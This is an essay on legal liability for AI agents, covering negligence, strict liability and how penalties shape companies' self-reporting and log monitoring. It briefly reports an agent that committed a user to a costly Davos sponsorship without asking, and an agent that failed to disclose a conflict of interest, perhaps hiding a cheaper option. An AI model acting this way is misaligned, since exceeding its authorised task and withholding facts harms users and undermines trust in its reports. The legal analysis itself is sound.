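A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. Both are hard to prove when nobody can explain why an agent acted. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, while he slept. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

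No developer could have foreseen that particular sponsorship, but it was foreseeable that some agent would exceed its instructions. Some scholars want courts to ask about foreseeability at this general level. Yao replies that this can establish a duty of care but does not settle how to divide fault between the user and the developer. He suggests using the log to find where the agent departed from its authorised task, which a court can do without knowing why the model departed from it. In the Davos case, that was when the agent committed Heyneman to a large payment without asking him.

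This method is harder to apply to silence. A log can show that the agent sent no message about the $425 offer, but that silence was a departure only if a rule required a message before the purchase. A statute listing the events that require disclosure would give the court that rule.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, report that many scholars favour strict product liability for AI failures because the systems are opaque. Users may not be able to detect or correct a defect, so the provider can often avoid the harm more cheaply. But software is partly a product and partly a service, and American courts usually judge services by the standard of reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think AI agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, which favours a negligence standard.

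Even under product liability, courts sometimes consider whether the manufacturer took enough care. In design defect cases, American courts may compare the product with safer designs the manufacturer could have used. When an opaque model withholds a fact, it may be impossible to identify a different training method that would have made it disclose that fact.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. It may not be, because a provider that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose an agent service earns its provider $600,000 a year but, despite every reasonable precaution, causes $1 million of harm to strangers each year. Under negligence, the provider would owe nothing and would keep the service running. Under strict liability, it would lose $400,000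 a year, so it would have to make the service safer, charge more or withdraw it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that, for companies generally, only strict liability makes a firm consider the full cost of its activity when it decides how much to do.

Providers object that they can't predict how customers will use an agent, which leaves them with a risk they can't measure. Gabison and Xian recommend that providers and users divide the risk by contract once the law has made clear who is liable by default. That may work between two companies, but a stranger harmed by the agent has no contract with either of them, and a consumer can rarely negotiate one.

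The case for strict liability is particularly strong when an agent fails to disclose a conflict of interest. The user loses the chance to choose the cheaper record player whether the model overlooked the listing or deliberately hid it, so compensation for the $25 shouldn't depend on which it was. The reason the agent didn't disclose the conflict matters more for punishment. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Gervais and Nay's framework for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Opacity is one of the framework's five factors, though no court has adopted the framework as a test. Since every large model is opaque to some degree, it would be fairer to count only opacity that the company could have avoided, for example by keeping a log.

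### When a company gains by reporting itself

A company that discovers a breach has to decide whether to report it or hope that nobody finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the condition under which reporting pays:

penalty after reporting ≤ chance of detection × full penalty

If a company has a 20% chance of being caught and the full penalty is $5 million, silence costs it $1 million on average. It will therefore report if reporting reduces the penalty to less than $1 million. A reduction to $900,000 hardly weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to risk a breach expects to pay $900,000 instead of an average of $1 million.

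The authority also learns of many more breaches. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have committed a breach, and the authority inspects 20% of them at random. Without self-reporting, it inspects 200 companies and finds about 20 breaches. If the penalty for companies that report themselves is low enough, all 100 guilty companies come forward, and the authority needs to inspect only 180 of the other 900 to keep the chance of detection at 20%. About 80 more groups of victims could then learn what happened to them.

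An authority can reduce its own penalty for a company that reports a breach, but it usually can't cancel the damages victims could win in lawsuits. If victims would recover $800,000 once they knew of the breach, a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of paying $5.8 million in penalty and damages, or $1.16 million on average. Reporting costs $800,000 plus the reduced penalty, so that penalty must be under $360,000 for reporting to be cheaper.

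SB 53 fines large developers at most $1 million. If a developer that failed to report had a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $200,000. A developer that expected a report to bring lawsuits costing several million dollars would have a financial reason not to report.

### When a company prefers not to look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that those who cause harm know they have done so. The deployer of an AI agent may not know until it searches its logs, and the search can create evidence against it. Suppose monitoring its logs raises the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, because regulators and courts can obtain the results. The average cost of a breach then rises from $1 million to $3 million. Monitoring may also prevent some breaches, but on these figures it would have to prevent more than two-thirds of them to save the deployer any money.

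Strict liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees, a problem Jennifer Arlen set out in a 1994 article, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Arlen and Kraakman explain that strict liability encourages monitoring to the extent that monitoring reduces misconduct, but discourages it to the extent that monitoring exposes the misconduct that remains. This is a serious drawback of strict liability for AI agents, because most of what they do goes unseen without monitoring.

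A reduced penalty for reported breaches has to be low enough that companies look for breaches as well as report them. If the penalty were $2 million, a company that had already found a breach would report it, because silence would cost $3 million on average. But a company that had not yet looked would do better not to, because ignorance would cost it only $1 million. The legislature could reduce the penalty for reported breaches to under $1 million, or make ignorance more expensive. With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty of more than $10 million for an unmonitored breach would raise the average cost of ignorance above $2 million.

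Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine strict liability with duties to monitor, investigate and report. Companies that fail in these duties face high penalties, while those that fulfil them pay a lower penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. The table applies that formula to a breach that does $1 million of harm.

| What the company does | Chance of detection | Penalty if detected | Average cost |
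|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | 20% | $5 million | $1 million |
| Monitors, with no change in the penalty | 60% | $5 million | $3 million |
| Monitors, with the penalty adjusted | 60% | $1.67 million | $1 million |

With the adjusted penalty, monitoring no longer makes each breach more expensive, so the company keeps the benefit of preventing each one. The main difficulty is estimating the chance of detection, which is still largely guesswork for AI agents.

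This combination also fits what courts can judge. A spending limit prevents breaches without making them easier to detect, and the company probably knows better than a judge which limits work. Arlen and Kraakman generally favour strict liability for such measures. A log makes breaches easier to detect, and a court can check fairly easily whether the company kept it, so a specific duty to keep one works better.

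Legislators have also tried to keep companies' internal audits out of court by making them privileged. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some form of this privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that these laws did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. A similar privilege for the logs of AI agents would be worse, because the log may be the only evidence a user has.

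Their analysis doesn't fully carry over to AI agents, because monitoring deters employees through fear of punishment, which software doesn't feel. A deployer has to act on what it finds, for example by retraining the agent or removing a tool, so the reduction for reporting should depend on whether it does.

Large penalties also do little to deter companies that can't pay them. A deployer with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so if the chance of detection is 20%, its expected loss is at most $100,000, however large the statutory penalty. For such a firm, a modest fine for failing to keep a log may be more effective, because an inspector can impose it without first discovering a disclosure breach.
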